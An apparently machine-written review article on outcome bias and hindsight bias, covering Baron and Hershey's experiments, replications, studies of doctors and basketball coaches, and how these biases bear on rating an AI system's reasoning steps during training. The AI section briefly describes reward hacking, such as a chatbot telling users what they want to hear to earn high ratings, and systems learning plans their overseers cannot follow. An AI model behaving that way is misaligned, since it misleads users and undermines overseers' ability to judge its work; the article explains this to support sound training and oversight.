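# Outcome bias, hindsight bias and process accountability in human evaluation of decisions

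## What makes a decision good, and what its result can show

Outcome bias is the tendency to rate the same decision higher after a good result than after a bad one, although the result adds nothing relevant to the decision's quality. Hindsight bias is the related tendency to overestimate how likely or foreseeable an outcome was once it is known. Psychologists have studied hindsight bias since the 1970s and outcome bias, under that name, since the 1980s, mostly with cases from medicine, gambling and the law. In related work, organizational researchers study what changes when people must justify how they worked (process accountability) or what they achieved (outcome accountability).

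Both literatures matter to anyone who judges other people's decisions, including juries, medical boards, managers and voters. In the 2020s they have also become relevant to people who train AI systems, because part of that training now involves scoring a system's work one step at a time, often before anyone knows the final result.

### Good decisions that end badly

Suppose a doctor can choose between two treatments for the same illness, equal in cost and side effects. One cures 90 patients in 100 and the other cures 60. A doctor who knows these figures and picks the first has made a good decision, even though one patient in ten will stay ill. The doctor could not have known when choosing which patients those would be.

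The standard view among decision analysts is that a decision is a bet, so its quality depends on the stakes and the odds. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, quote the decision analyst Ward Edwards for this view. Decision quality, in this sense, means how good a choice was given the information, odds and values available at the time. The result also depends on chance.

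Bad decisions can end well for the same reason. The law-review essay *Hindsight Evidence* describes a hypothetical father who manages his children's money and bets half of it on black at a casino roulette table. The chance of losing is 52.6%. If the ball lands on black, the children are richer, but the father was just as imprudent as if it had landed on red.

The quality of a decision also depends on values, about which a result can show even less. The same essay compares a treatment that costs $1,000,000 and has a 25% chance of saving a patient with one that costs $50,000 and has a 15% chance. Which choice was better depends on whether ten more percentage points of survival are worth $950,000, and no individual patient's survival or death can show that.

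### Who knew what

Results can still be useful to a judge, depending on what the judge already knows. Baron and Hershey sort the relevant information by who has it. Actor Information is known only to the decision maker at the time of the decision, Judge Information only to the person evaluating the decision later, and Joint Information to both. The result is usually Judge Information.

A result can't have been a reason for or against a decision made before it, but it can be a clue to what the decision maker knew (Actor Information). A judge who doesn't know what odds the decision maker faced may reasonably suppose that an outcome was more probable if it happened than if it didn't. In the extreme case where the judge knows only that a space shuttle exploded, Baron and Hershey think it fair to start from the hypothesis that somebody decided badly.

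One question in *Sherrod v. Berry*, which *Hindsight Evidence* discusses at length, was whether the jury should hear that a man shot by police was unarmed. A police officer had approached a car whose passenger fitted the description of a robber. When the driver reached into his coat, the officer shot him dead. The officer described a quick movement, as if toward a gun, but other witnesses disputed that description.

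A majority of the appeals court said no, reasoning that the jury must not have more information than the officer had when he fired. The dissenting judges thought the fact that the driver had no gun could help the jury work out how he had moved and whether to believe the officer. In Baron and Hershey's terms, the majority treated this fact only as Judge Information, while the dissenters wanted to use it to recover Actor Information, which here means what the officer saw. The dissenters' inference seems sound, since a man with no gun is less likely to move as if he were drawing one, but its strength has to be calculated.

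### When a result is fair evidence

In the example of the two treatments, suppose that the judge can't see how the doctor chose. Suppose also that 70% of doctors are careful. They check the records and pick the treatment that works 90% of the time. The other 30% are careless and end up with the one that works 60% of the time. The treatment fails, and the judge has to estimate how likely it is that this doctor was careful.

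Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the answer:

$$P(\text{careful} \mid \text{failure}) = \frac{0.10 \times 0.70}{0.10 \times 0.70 + 0.40 \times 0.30} = \frac{0.07}{0.19} \approx 0.37$$

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 doctors, the 700 careful ones produce 70 failures and the 300 careless ones produce 120. Careful doctors therefore account for 70 of the 190 failures, or about 37%, and 630 of the 810 successes, or about 78%.

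A failure therefore lowers the probability of care from 0.70 to 0.37, while a success raises it only to 0.78. The effects differ in size because careless doctors fail four times as often as careful ones, but careful doctors succeed only one and a half times as often as careless ones. These two ratios, called likelihood ratios, measure how strong the evidence from each result is. When the ratio is one, as with the roulette wheel, the result is no evidence either way. *Hindsight Evidence* has a more symmetrical example, in which half of all decisions are good, 75% of the good ones turn out well and 75% of the bad ones turn out badly. A bad result then raises the probability of a bad decision from 50% to 75%, and a good result lowers it to 25%.

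Even when it is fair to treat a result as evidence, a single result is weak evidence. A hospital that dismissed any doctor who had one failure would lose 70 careful doctors and keep 180 careless ones.

The result also counts for less as the judge learns more by other means. Suppose the judge has read the case notes and is already fairly sure that the doctor was careful. With the same success rates, the same rule gives:

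| Probability of care before the result | After a failure | After a success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the last and most important row, the judge already sees everything the actor knew and did, so the result should not change the judgment. *Motivating Careerists* (2020) reaches the same conclusion in political economy. It models a principal who decides whether to keep a policymaker in office. Once the principal has observed the policymaker's choices and how they were carried out, the principal ignores the policy's outcome, because it reveals nothing more about the kind of person in office.

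One other legitimate use of results is to inform the next decision, without changing the rating of the last one. Someone who draws a red card from a deck of unknown composition learns something about the deck. Baron and Hershey point out that such learning needs a series of similar decisions, and that people learn nothing from a draw from an ordinary deck, because they already know its composition.

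### How often does the excuse apply?

An experimenter therefore can't show outcome bias just by showing that people take results into account, because those people may be sensibly inferring something they weren't told. Baron and Hershey (1988) accepted this and designed their experiments, in which people rated medical decisions and gambles, to leave no Actor Information to infer. In *Judgment by outcomes*, Hershey and Baron (1992) used the same point to criticize other research, arguing that a result is a valid though imperfect sign of decision quality whenever the decision maker has, or should have, more information than the judge.

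In *Judgment by Outcomes*, a reply in the same journal, Lipshitz (1995) objected that this argument is a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of reasoning from "if careless, then failure" and "failure" to "therefore careless". The objection is strong against a judge who jumps to that conclusion but much weaker against one who moves from 0.70 to 0.37, because Bayes' rule justifies that change and determines its size. Lipshitz also argued that how people judge by outcomes is worth studying whether or not one calls it a bias, which is harder to dismiss.

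In *Finding Error*, the legal scholar Sanchirico (2003) stated the conditions for the excuse more exactly. Using a result to judge what someone else knew is rational if that person may have been in a position to know the odds and may now be unable or unwilling to reveal everything they knew. Both conditions are common in court. A manufacturer, for example, knows more about a product's dangers than a jury does and has reason to keep quiet about them.

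Sanchirico also worked out how large the adjustment should be in a simple case. One urn holds 75 red balls and 25 black, another holds the reverse, and a coin toss decides which urn is used. One group privately sees a ball drawn from that urn. The ball is put back, and then that group and a second group both see a red ball drawn. The second group must now estimate how likely it is that the ball in the private draw was also red.

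Before the public draw, the chance that the private ball was red was 50%. The public red ball makes it 75% likely that the urn is the mostly red one, so the chance that the private ball was also red becomes 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 62.5%. The second group should therefore change its estimate about the urn by 25 percentage points but its estimate about what the first group saw by only 12.5, because the private ball was an unreliable guide to the urn. People ignore this unreliability when they feel that a bad result proves the decision maker must have known it was coming.

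Sanchirico doubted that even Baron and Hershey had fully removed the difference in information between judge and actor, because their subjects might have imagined that a doctor knew things about the patient that the written case left out. He also suggested that if jurors make the rational adjustment only in part, hindsight bias might supply the rest, and a reform that removed the bias would then make verdicts worse. That is possible, but it would be quite a coincidence if one error were the right size to correct the other.

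In *Hindsight Bias is not a Bias*, the philosopher Hedden raises a more troublesome point. Even a judge who has all of the actor's evidence may not know what it supports. Hedden imagines someone with complete data on a chemical and a rare cancer who has forgotten how to write down one step of the statistical analysis. One version of the step gives an exposed person a 0.999 probability of cancer, and the other gives 0.001. The analyst can't tell which is right and considers them equally likely. Then an exposed person turns out to have the cancer. By Bayes' rule, the analyst should now be 99.9% confident in the first calculation, although the original data haven't changed.

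So the last row of the table needs a qualification. The result should change nothing for a judge who sees everything the actor knew *and* can tell how strongly it supports each possible outcome. Experiments that state the odds mostly meet both conditions, but real evaluations often don't. Hedden concedes that people may shift their view further than the result warrants.

*Assessing the evidence for outcome bias and hindsight bias* (2024), a reply to Hedden, argues that psychologists mostly haven't overlooked these legitimate inferences. It finds that researchers often design their studies around them, and that ample evidence for both biases remains.

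*Understanding Outcome Bias* (Brownback and Kuhn, 2019) supports that verdict with one of the cleanest designs. "Agents" spent money to raise a "principal's" chance of winning a prize, and the principal could then pay to punish the agent. The principal saw exactly how much the agent had spent and luck decided the rest, so winning or losing added no information about effort. Principals still punished bad luck as heavily as they would have punished a drop in effort of 1.4 standard deviations. Punishing someone differs from rating a decision, and principals who lost may have lashed out in disappointment. But uninvolved third parties punished bad luck just as heavily, and other outsiders, whom the experimenters paid for accurate guesses, believed that lucky agents worked harder in general.

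Another defence of judging by results is that it gives people a reason to work hard. A firm that can't see how hard its staff work may have to pay them more when revenue is high. If the scheme succeeds, everyone works hard, so low revenue reflects bad luck rather than idleness. The forum post *Don't punish yourself for bad luck* draws the odd conclusion that the best contract punishes only bad luck. The incentive argument is a good reason to pay by results, but it doesn't justify thinking worse of an unlucky worker. It also applies only when the firm can't observe effort. Brownback and Kuhn cite the classic economic finding that when effort is observable, paying by results weakens incentives and shares risk badly.

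The excuse is good when the judge knows much less than the actor, as courts and boards of directors often do, and it weakens as that difference in knowledge shrinks. A judge who has a complete record of the work and the skill to read it has almost no excuse.

### Rating steps without a result

An AI system working on a hard problem leaves something like a complete record. A language model (a system trained to produce text) may write out a proof line by line, or act as an agent that runs commands, reads the output and decides what to do next. Developers improve such systems by reinforcement learning, which gives some behaviour a numerical reward so that it becomes more frequent.

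The simplest reward depends only on the final answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it as a function that equals one if an automatic check finds that answer correct and zero otherwise. Such rewards are easy to compute where a check exists, but they don't show which step caused the success or failure. The alternative is process-based training, in which the developer trains the system on the sum of ratings for its intermediate steps, and not only on its final result. A step rater is the person or other model that supplies those ratings.

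The example of the doctors shows why developers want this. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that a single score for a whole attempt penalizes the correct steps in failed attempts and reinforces the wrong steps in successful ones. Such attempts are like the 70 careful doctors who fail and the 180 careless ones who succeed. The final result may be an even poorer guide when the system works as an agent. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that training on final judgments alone taught models to locate the first faulty step, but with smaller and less consistent gains on agent tasks than in mathematics. It attributes this difference to agents failing by leaving out an action, gathering too little evidence or exploring without purpose, often with no single step that is plainly wrong.

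*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), which reports early experiments on school mathematics, recommends as a rule of thumb outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback otherwise. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) calls rating each step the gold standard for assigning credit, but notes that an expert has to evaluate every step of every attempt unless a formal checker can do it. Its mathematics also treats the resulting labels as the truth about each step, although in practice they are judgments made by a person or a model. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that models trained to rate steps can be biased and miscalibrated, and are open to reward hacking.

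Reward hacking means getting a high reward through behaviour the designers did not want. A familiar example is a chatbot that learns to tell users what they want to hear because users rate such answers highly. If a step rater has a predictable weakness, training will tend to produce behaviour that exploits it.

The rater often has no final result to go on. The work may be unfinished when the rating is due, or there may be no reliable measure of success, a situation in which the rule of thumb recommends process feedback. Some developers also withhold the result on purpose. In *MONA*, a training method from Google DeepMind (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), an overseer estimates how useful each step will be later, and the ratings can't depend on observing what the step led to. This restriction is meant to stop the system from learning plans that produce impressive results by means the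 overseer doesn't understand.

This prevents outcome bias, since nobody can be swayed by a result that nobody has seen. The rater also has most of the information the actor had, because the problem and the earlier steps are on the page. But the rater may lack Hedden's other ingredient, the ability to tell what that information supports. Farquhar and colleagues give an example from the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that is now known as Move 37. Top players could see the whole board and still thought the move was a blunder, but after the game they recognized it as brilliant. A step rater scoring the move when it was played would have marked it down, and the result would have been fair evidence that the rater was wrong.

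Model raters are also sensitive to results. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026) had language models score the same records of agents' work, first without the final verdict and then with it. Seeing the verdict improved the main judge's ability to tell good runs from bad by 0.103, and a second judge's by 0.071. Showing the judge a reference solution, or hiding all the raw output of the agent's tools, made little difference. Some of the improvement from seeing the verdict is presumably legitimate Bayesian inference. But the judge may not be reading the steps very closely, since the verdict affected its performance much more than the evidence did.

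A rater who must score a step's usefulness without knowing the result has to form some expectation of where the step leads. This is proper because the odds are part of decision quality, but it is a mistake to treat the expectation as a result. A real failure is new evidence about the step, whereas the rater infers an imagined failure from the step itself, so marking the step down again for it counts the same evidence twice. Do raters replace the missing result with an honest estimate of the odds, or do they imagine a single ending and judge by that?

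## How a known result changes ratings of a decision

If step raters judge a step by the outcome they imagine, how much this distorts their ratings depends on how strongly outcomes sway people in general. That is easiest to measure with real outcomes. Baron and Hershey measured it in five experiments, designed so that participants could learn nothing from the outcome about what the decision maker had known.

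### The bypass operation

Baron and Hershey's best-known case concerns a 55-year-old man who has had to stop working because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of people who have the operation die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies. They picked 8% after pilot tests because it made the choice look difficult.

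Twenty students at the University of Pennsylvania rated this decision and others like it. The scale ran from 3 (clearly correct, and the opposite would be inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable), and 0 meant the decision and its opposite were equally good. Baron and Hershey reminded the students to rate the thinking behind the decision. Every student rated both versions of each case, with other cases in between. The physician's decision to operate scored 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven such pairs, ratings averaged 0.70 points higher when the result was good.

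A good result added 0.48 points even in cases where the patient made the decision, and a patient is unlikely to have medical knowledge beyond what the students had read. The increase was larger for physicians, at 0.80 points. A few students may have suspected that the physician knew more than they did, or they may hold professionals to a harsher standard.

One case allows a check against the right answer. A patient has one of two equally likely diseases, A or B, and the physician must choose between two imperfect tests before treating. Test 1 correctly identifies 92% of patients with A and 80% of patients with B. For Test 2 the figures are 86% and 98%. Treatment always cures A but cures B only one time in three. The patient's chance of a cure is therefore:

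$$\text{Test 1: } 0.5 \times 0.92 + 0.5 \times 0.80 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.593$$

$$\text{Test 2: } 0.5 \times 0.86 + 0.5 \times 0.98 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \approx 0.593$$

The tests are equally good, so the correct rating for choosing Test 1 is 0. When the patient recovered, the students' average ratings were −0.07 and −0.22 (depending on which disease the test had indicated), both close to 0. When the treatment failed, the averages were −1.30 and −1.35. These were the two largest gaps in the experiment.

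A second experiment, with 41 people and a scale from −30 to 30, gave similar results. A good result added about five points to a physician's decision to operate and about four to a patient's. It also included a new case, in which a woman has a 5% chance of cancer. She and her physician agree to treat it at once only if the chance is 20% or more. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but would also raise a false alarm in 20% of healthy patients. Even a positive X-ray would leave the chance of cancer too low:

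$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.80}{0.05 \times 0.80 + 0.95 \times 0.20} = \frac{0.04}{0.23} \approx 0.17$$

The X-ray is useless, costs money and carries some risk, so the physician should skip it. Physicians who skipped it got an average rating of −1.0 if the woman turned out to be healthy and −9.3 if she had cancer. Physicians who ordered it got 16.8 if she was healthy and 11.2 if she had cancer. The result changed these ratings by six to eight points, but the participants' mistaken belief that the X-ray was useful changed them by about 18 to 20. Outcome bias isn't always the biggest error in a rating, and hiding the result would not have helped participants see that the X-ray was useless.

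### Gambles, won and missed

In their third experiment, Baron and Hershey used gambles, which make it harder for participants to imagine extra facts than medical stories do. They told 40 participants to assume that a fair roulette wheel decided every chance event and that the person choosing had no other relevant information.

In one pair of cases, a man visiting a holiday property can take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300. The gamble is worth $240 on average, though a cautious person could reasonably prefer the $200. Participants rated his decision to gamble 7.5 on the scale from −30 to 30 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. Over four such pairs, winning added 9.91 points, about twice the effect of a successful operation.

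Even if he took the $200, the man learned how the gamble would have turned out. His decision to take the money scored 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won. The average effect of these missed results was 5.03 points. So people can rate a decision lower because the rejected option would have turned out better by luck, even when the decision produced exactly what the decision maker expected. Baron and Hershey connect this with regret theory, in which people compare what they get with what they would have got by choosing differently.

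### Do people think results should count?

After the first experiment, Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they ought to take results into account. One was unsure, and seven said no, although all seven had rated successful decisions higher than unsuccessful ones. Four students said they had ignored the results, but they had rated successes 0.29 to 1.43 points higher.

Because eight people is a tiny group, Baron and Hershey asked every participant in the fourth experiment whether the result should affect a rating of the decision. They also told participants that the physician who made the decision did not perform the operation and had no control over who did, which removed some legitimate reasons for using the result. Of the 33 participants, 29 wrote that the result should not matter, and the analysis excluded the other four. Among the 29, a good result still raised ratings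 by 2.90 points on the scale from −30 to 30. Many admitted afterwards that the results had probably influenced them, and most of these said they had not thought much about the matter until they saw the question.

The same participants predicted the physician's future competence on a scale from 0 to 100. A good result raised the prediction by 3.41 points, even among people who had said that the result should not affect this prediction either. This effect is less reliable than it looks, because more than half of it came from one of the six pairs of cases.

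The last experiment was about trusting someone else with a decision. Baron asked 111 students in his class on decision-making to imagine that another student would choose between two decks of cards, and that a red card would win them $20 each. One deck was half red and half black, and the other was a "mystery deck" of unknown composition. The other student chose twice, taking a different deck each time, and either won both times or lost both times. Baron and Hershey measured how much money it would take for participants to let the other student make the next two choices, both before and after they learned the results of the first two.

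If every mix of cards is equally likely at the start, drawing a red card from the mystery deck raises the chance of another red from one half to about two-thirds. A student who wins with the mystery deck and then switches to the ordinary deck is therefore giving up an advantage, while one who loses and switches is choosing well. But participants tended to become more willing to let the student decide after a win and less willing after a loss, even though the switch was a mistake after a win and sensible after a loss. After the win, 13 became more willing and one less willing, while after the loss, three became more willing and 12 less.

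Only one of the participants whose willingness changed with the result cited the result as a reason for their opinion of the other student. Several said that it was all luck. Asking such people to explain their ratings would probably not reveal the bias.

### Larger samples

These were small experiments on students at one university. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people recruited online, after preregistering their plans and analyses. Each participant saw only one version, so nobody could compare a success with a failure or try to rate the two consistently.

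On average, participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, and the patient's decision 1.76 and 0.90. The gaps were 1.10 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual ratings vary) for the physician and 0.77 for the patient, which are large for a psychology experiment. But the average rating after a death was still above zero. Participants mostly thought the operation had been a reasonable choice, though they were less sure after a death.

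The replication differs from the original in one respect. When participants were asked whether they should take the result into account, their average answers were between 4.1 and 4.5 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes". Only 44 people said they should not. (The article's discussion section describes these 44 as the people who thought outcomes important, but their answers show the opposite.) Those 44 still rated the decision 0.64 standard deviations higher after a success, but with so few people the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08.

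Most of the overall effect therefore comes from people who, by their own account, were doing what they thought right, which is a different problem from a bias that people disown. This pattern might be partly an effect of the procedure, since participants had to answer correctly whether the operation had succeeded before they could rate the decision. Aiyer and colleagues acknowledge that this may have drawn attention to the result or suggested that it was supposed to matter. They also asked about the importance of results after participants had rated the decision, when some may have been justifying the rating they had just given. Baron and Hershey told their students to rate the quality of thinking, so the students may have understood the task more narrowly.

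In a still larger survey, *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) put a more unusual version of the case to 2,058 Americans as one of more than 500 questions. The stated risk of death was 8% in the version where the operation succeeded and 2% in the version where the patient died. The physician in the fatal version had therefore made the better decision, because the expected benefit was the same and the risk of death was a quarter as high.

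Participants nevertheless gave that physician 0.88 on average, against 1.66 for the one who took the greater risk and succeeded. When the same people answered again a few weeks later, the averages were 1.04 and 1.64. The survey changed both the outcome and the risk, so the gap of 0.78 does not isolate the effect of outcome bias. If anything, the gap is probably too small, since the difference in risk should have pushed ratings the other way. However, some people may have suspected a blunder, because a death at odds of one in 50 looks more suspicious than one at odds of one in 12.

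Toubia and colleagues also gave a language model each participant's other survey answers and had it respond as that person would. These simulated participants all approved of the physician's decision, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the two versions. This does not establish that language models are free of outcome bias. The simulated participants may just have trusted medicine, since they were also far more willing than the real ones to accept a risky vaccine, and the model judges described earlier were sensitive to a final verdict.

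### Why results sway people

Baron and Hershey offered three explanations. The one they tested most directly is that a result draws attention to some arguments at the expense of others. When a patient dies on the operating table, the risk of death comes to mind more readily as a reason against operating, even for someone who is trying to forget the result.

To test this explanation, Baron and Hershey asked participants how important various considerations were, such as the chance that an operation might kill the patient. If the explanation is right, arguments for the decision should seem more important after a good result, and arguments against it should seem more important after a bad one. This happened when physicians decided on surgery, but not when patients did or in the X-ray case. It also happened with gambles that people won or lost, but not with gambles they had turned down. Baron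 and Hershey wrote that they could not explain the mixed results for the medical cases, and concluded that attention accounts for only part of the bias.

The replication provides a little evidence for this explanation. Some participants objected that the physician should not have made such a decision on the patient's behalf, which is equally valid whether the patient lives or dies. Yet when the physician decided, 29 people cited ethical concerns after a death and only 16 after a success.

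Another explanation is that people overapply a useful rule, which is to judge decisions by their results. Someone used to relying on results may keep doing so even when a roulette wheel determines them, making them useless as evidence about the decision. This explanation fits the gambles well, and it also fits the online participants, most of whom endorsed the rule when asked. But none of these experiments varied how often the rule had worked for people in the past, so the evidence is only circumstantial.

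The remaining explanation is that people treat luck as a personal trait. One participant wrote that a good outcome "shows that the physician has good luck with his decisions." Anyone who believes this has reason to want the lucky card player to choose again and to predict a bright future for the lucky physician. But Baron and Hershey did not test this idea separately, and people would respond the same way if they were overusing the rule about results.

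They also acknowledged that participants may not fully believe what an experimenter tells them about the decision maker's knowledge. Sanchirico later suspected much the same. Such disbelief is unlikely to be the full explanation, given Brownback and Kuhn's experiment, in which effort was fully visible.

Aiyer and colleagues also tested whether responsibility or social norms could explain the effect. Participants assigned more responsibility to the decision maker after a success (6.01 on a seven-point scale) than after a death (5.51), contrary to the idea that people blame the decision maker more when things go wrong, and responsibility did not help to explain the ratings. Participants who read about a success were more inclined to think that most people would have made the same choice, and this belief accounted for roughly 15% of the effect. The researchers call this analysis exploratory,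 and because participants answered the question about norms after rating the decision, the rating may have shaped the belief.

### Doctors

People might expect experience to remove this bias, at least in their own field. Liaw, Welsh and colleagues (2019) surveyed 181 doctors and medical students for *Individual Differences, Expertise and Outcome Bias in Medical Decision Making*. In one set of questions, a friend turns down a guaranteed $10 to bet on a coin toss. Heads pays $15, $20 or about $40, depending on the version, which makes the bet bad, neutral or good.

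The participants could tell good bets from bad ones, but they also rated each kind higher when it won, by an average of about 0.4 points per pair on a five-point scale. Of the 181 participants, 86 favoured winning bets overall, 86 showed no difference and nine favoured losing ones.

Liaw and colleagues also wrote three medical cases, but these are weaker evidence because the case with a bad result involved a different patient and a different operation from the two with good results. Any difference in ratings may therefore be due to the medical details rather than the result. Still, people who showed more bias about coin tosses tended to show more in the medical cases (a correlation of 0.38), which suggests that susceptibility is partly a stable trait.

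Senior doctors showed less bias than students. On the betting questions, scored from 0 (no bias) to 12, students averaged 1.8 and attending physicians, who have finished their training, averaged 0.6. This could mean that doctors learn from practice to separate decisions from results. The researchers suggest that senior doctors may instead just be more confident and so less likely to revise a first impression.

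The paper also concludes that age reduces the bias, but in its statistical models, older participants showed more bias than younger ones at the same professional level. The age data are doubtful in any case, because an implausible number of medical students gave their age as 56 or over.

Liaw and colleagues cite earlier studies of doctors judging real medical care. Caplan, Posner and Cheney found in 1991 that the outcome affected anesthesiologists' ratings of whether other practitioners had given appropriate care. In 2004 Sacchi and Cherubini found a similar effect when doctors evaluated their own diagnostic decisions. The second finding gives more reason to doubt that experience will cure the bias, because a doctor who gains confidence after lucky successes and loses it after unlucky failures is learning from chance.

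Other professions seem to have the same problem. Aiyer and colleagues describe an experiment in which academic reviewers each received one of two versions of a fake manuscript, identical except that one reported a positive result and the other reported no effect. Reviewers were more likely to recommend the positive version for publication. This preference isn't purely a biased judgment of quality, since a journal may reasonably find a positive result more interesting.

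### Narrow wins and narrow losses

Experiments with written stories don't show whether people behave this way when their jobs depend on judging well. *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* (Lefgren, Platt and Price, 2015) examines this question in professional basketball. A team can learn something about its strategy from losing by 20 points, but it learns almost the same thing from losing by one point as from winning by one, since a single shot separates the two. So a coach who cares only about how well the strategy works should respond to a narrow loss in nearly the same way as to a narrow win.

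Price reports in Behavioral Scientist's *The Blame Game* that, in data from more than 20,000 National Basketball Association (NBA) games, coaches were 17% more likely to change their starting line-up after a close loss than after a close win. Yet teams that won by one point and teams that lost by one point had almost the same record over the five games before and the five games after, so the coaches were reacting to a result that carried very little information. BYU News' *moral victories might spare you losing again* reports changes after about a quarter of narrow wins and a third of narrow losses, a larger gap, perhaps because it counts more games as narrow. It adds that, according to the economists' model, the hasty changes backfired.

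The researchers also looked at a source of pure luck, how well a team's opponents shoot free throws. A free throw is an unopposed shot that follows a foul, so the team can do very little to stop it from going in, and betting markets can't predict which team will shoot free throws better on a given night. When opponents scored 80% of their free throws instead of 70%, the coach was about half a percentage point more likely to change the line-up for the next game. The effect is tiny, but it matters because it is hard to explain as sensible learning.

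An earlier version by Lefgren and colleagues (2011) reported the same pattern among professional football coaches, and Meier, Flepp and Franck confirmed it for the NBA in *Replication* (2023). It is less certain what this shows about the coaches' private opinions. A coach may know that a one-point loss means nothing and still change the line-up because the owner, the players or the fans expect a response. In that case the bias is theirs, and the coach is sensibly adapting to it.

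### A claim about ethics that failed

Outcome bias may also affect moral judgment, so that people condemn the same unethical act less if it happens to do no harm, but the evidence for this is weaker. In 2010 Gino, Shu and Bazerman reported that chance results changed observers' judgments of how ethical a decision was, especially when the observers could identify the victim. Li, Moore and colleagues (2025), a team that included Bazerman, tried to repeat the second study in that paper. The main preregistered analysis in *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* did not confirm the original result.

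Bazerman wrote that he had lost faith in the 2010 paper's claims and no longer stood by them. He posted this on Many Co-Authors, a website where researchers report who collected and held the data behind joint papers. He also reported there that Gino had been involved in collecting the data for all five studies and that he had never had access to the raw data.

*Assessing ethical behavior* reports two studies, one with business undergraduates and one with MBA students in full-time jobs, in which a person's results influenced ratings of how ethically that person had behaved. One failed replication therefore doesn't show that results never sway moral judgments, but the 2010 paper is no longer good evidence that outcome bias extends to ethics. The evidence on medical decisions and gambles doesn't depend on that paper.

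### How many people are biased, and in which direction?

An average effect can hide a lot of variation. In four of Baron and Hershey's experiments, the same person rated both versions of a case, so we can count how often the result changed the rating.

| What participants rated | Pairs | Better result rated higher | Better result rated lower | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical decisions (experiment 1) | 140 | 44.3% | 9.3% | 46.4% |
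| Medical decisions (experiment 2) | 244 | 49.1% | 16.0% | 34.8% |
| Gambles won or lost (experiment 3) | 160 | 60.0% | 11.9% | 28.1% |
| Gambles turned down (experiment 3) | 159 | 46.5% | 13.2% | 40.3% |
| Medical decisions (experiment 4) | 174 | 31.0% | 12.6% | 56.3% |
| Physician's future competence (experiment 4) | 150 | 26.7% | 11.3% | 62.0% |

(For medical decisions in experiment 4, the article prints 43.7% as the share of equal ratings. That appears to be the share of *unequal* ones, so the table gives the remainder.)

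In every row except the gambles won or lost, participants gave the decision with the better result a higher rating in fewer than half of the pairs. The other participants were not necessarily immune to outcome bias, because many told Baron and Hershey that they had remembered their earlier answer and repeated it, which they could do without understanding decision quality. A rater in ordinary life usually sees only one outcome and has no earlier answer to repeat.

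Showing each person a single version removes that problem but makes it impossible to count the biased individuals. In the online replication, ratings varied almost twice as much after a death as after a success, possibly because some participants marked the decision down severely while others barely reacted. If so, the average describes few of the raters, and the choice of rater could matter as much as whether the rater knows the result.

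The experiments also give little evidence about how people rate a decision without knowing its result, which is the condition a step rater works in. Aiyer and colleagues point out that neither their experiment nor the Baron and Hershey experiment they repeated included a group who rated the decision without learning how it ended. A gap of one point between success and failure could therefore mean that success inflates ratings, that failure depresses them, or some of each. The case of the two equally good tests suggests that failure depresses them, since ratings after a success were close to the correct value. The card game, which did include a measurement beforehand, suggests that both happen. Among participants who changed their minds, 18 of 19 moved up after wins and 20 of 25 moved down after losses. But participants learned which decks the other student chose at the same moment as they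 learned the result, so the result may not account for all of the change.

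## How a known result changes what seems to have been foreseeable

Unlike the outcome bias experiments, research on hindsight bias usually includes people who judge the case without learning how it ended. Researchers ask an informed group and an uninformed group how likely the result was, and tell the informed group to answer as if they didn't know it. The bias is the difference between the average answers:

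$$\text{hindsight bias} = P(\text{informed, trying to ignore the result}) - P(\text{uninformed})$$

If people who don't know the result give the home team a 50% chance of winning, and people who know that it won say they would have given it 60%, the hindsight bias is 10 percentage points.

The instruction to ignore the result matters because people can legitimately learn from a result, as they do from a card drawn from an unknown deck. Roese and Vohs's review *Hindsight Bias* (2012) gives the example of a new X-ray that shows a tumour. A doctor should use it to treat the patient, but not to conclude that a colleague should have seen the tumour in an earlier X-ray that looked normal.

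### A war with four endings

The classic experiments are in Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper. Students in Israel read a short account of a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 soldiers, but they were brave and knew how to fight in the mountains. The British commanders were used to the plains, and according to the account, British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses."

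One group read only this account. Each of four other groups also read a sentence reporting a different outcome: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, or a stalemate without one. The British won, so three of these four groups read something false. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account.

Students who read the same facts gave a side a higher chance of winning if they were also told that it had won. Those who weren't told the outcome gave a British victory a 33.8% chance, while those told that the British won gave it 57.2%. For a Gurkha victory, the corresponding figures were 21.3% and 38.4%.

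The British victory produced the largest difference in the experiment, 23.4 points. Fischhoff used four events, two of them with two different groups of students, which gave 24 comparisons. The informed group's estimate was higher in all 24, by 10.8 points on average. Reporting a result roughly doubled its perceived odds, though Fischhoff describes this as a doubling of its perceived likelihood. An estimate of 20%, or odds of one to four, would rise to about 33%, or one to two.

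Nobody had told these students to ignore the result, so they might have been learning from it. In a second experiment, Fischhoff gave 80 other students the same materials and told them to answer as they would have if they hadn't known what happened. The table shows the average probability, in per cent, that each group gave to the reported result of one event, a psychotherapy case about a Mrs Dewar.

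| Reported result | Uninformed | Informed | Informed, trying to ignore it | Hindsight bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome 1 | 26.6 | 43.1 | 36.4 | 9.8 |
| Outcome 2 | 15.8 | 23.2 | 28.8 | 13.0 |
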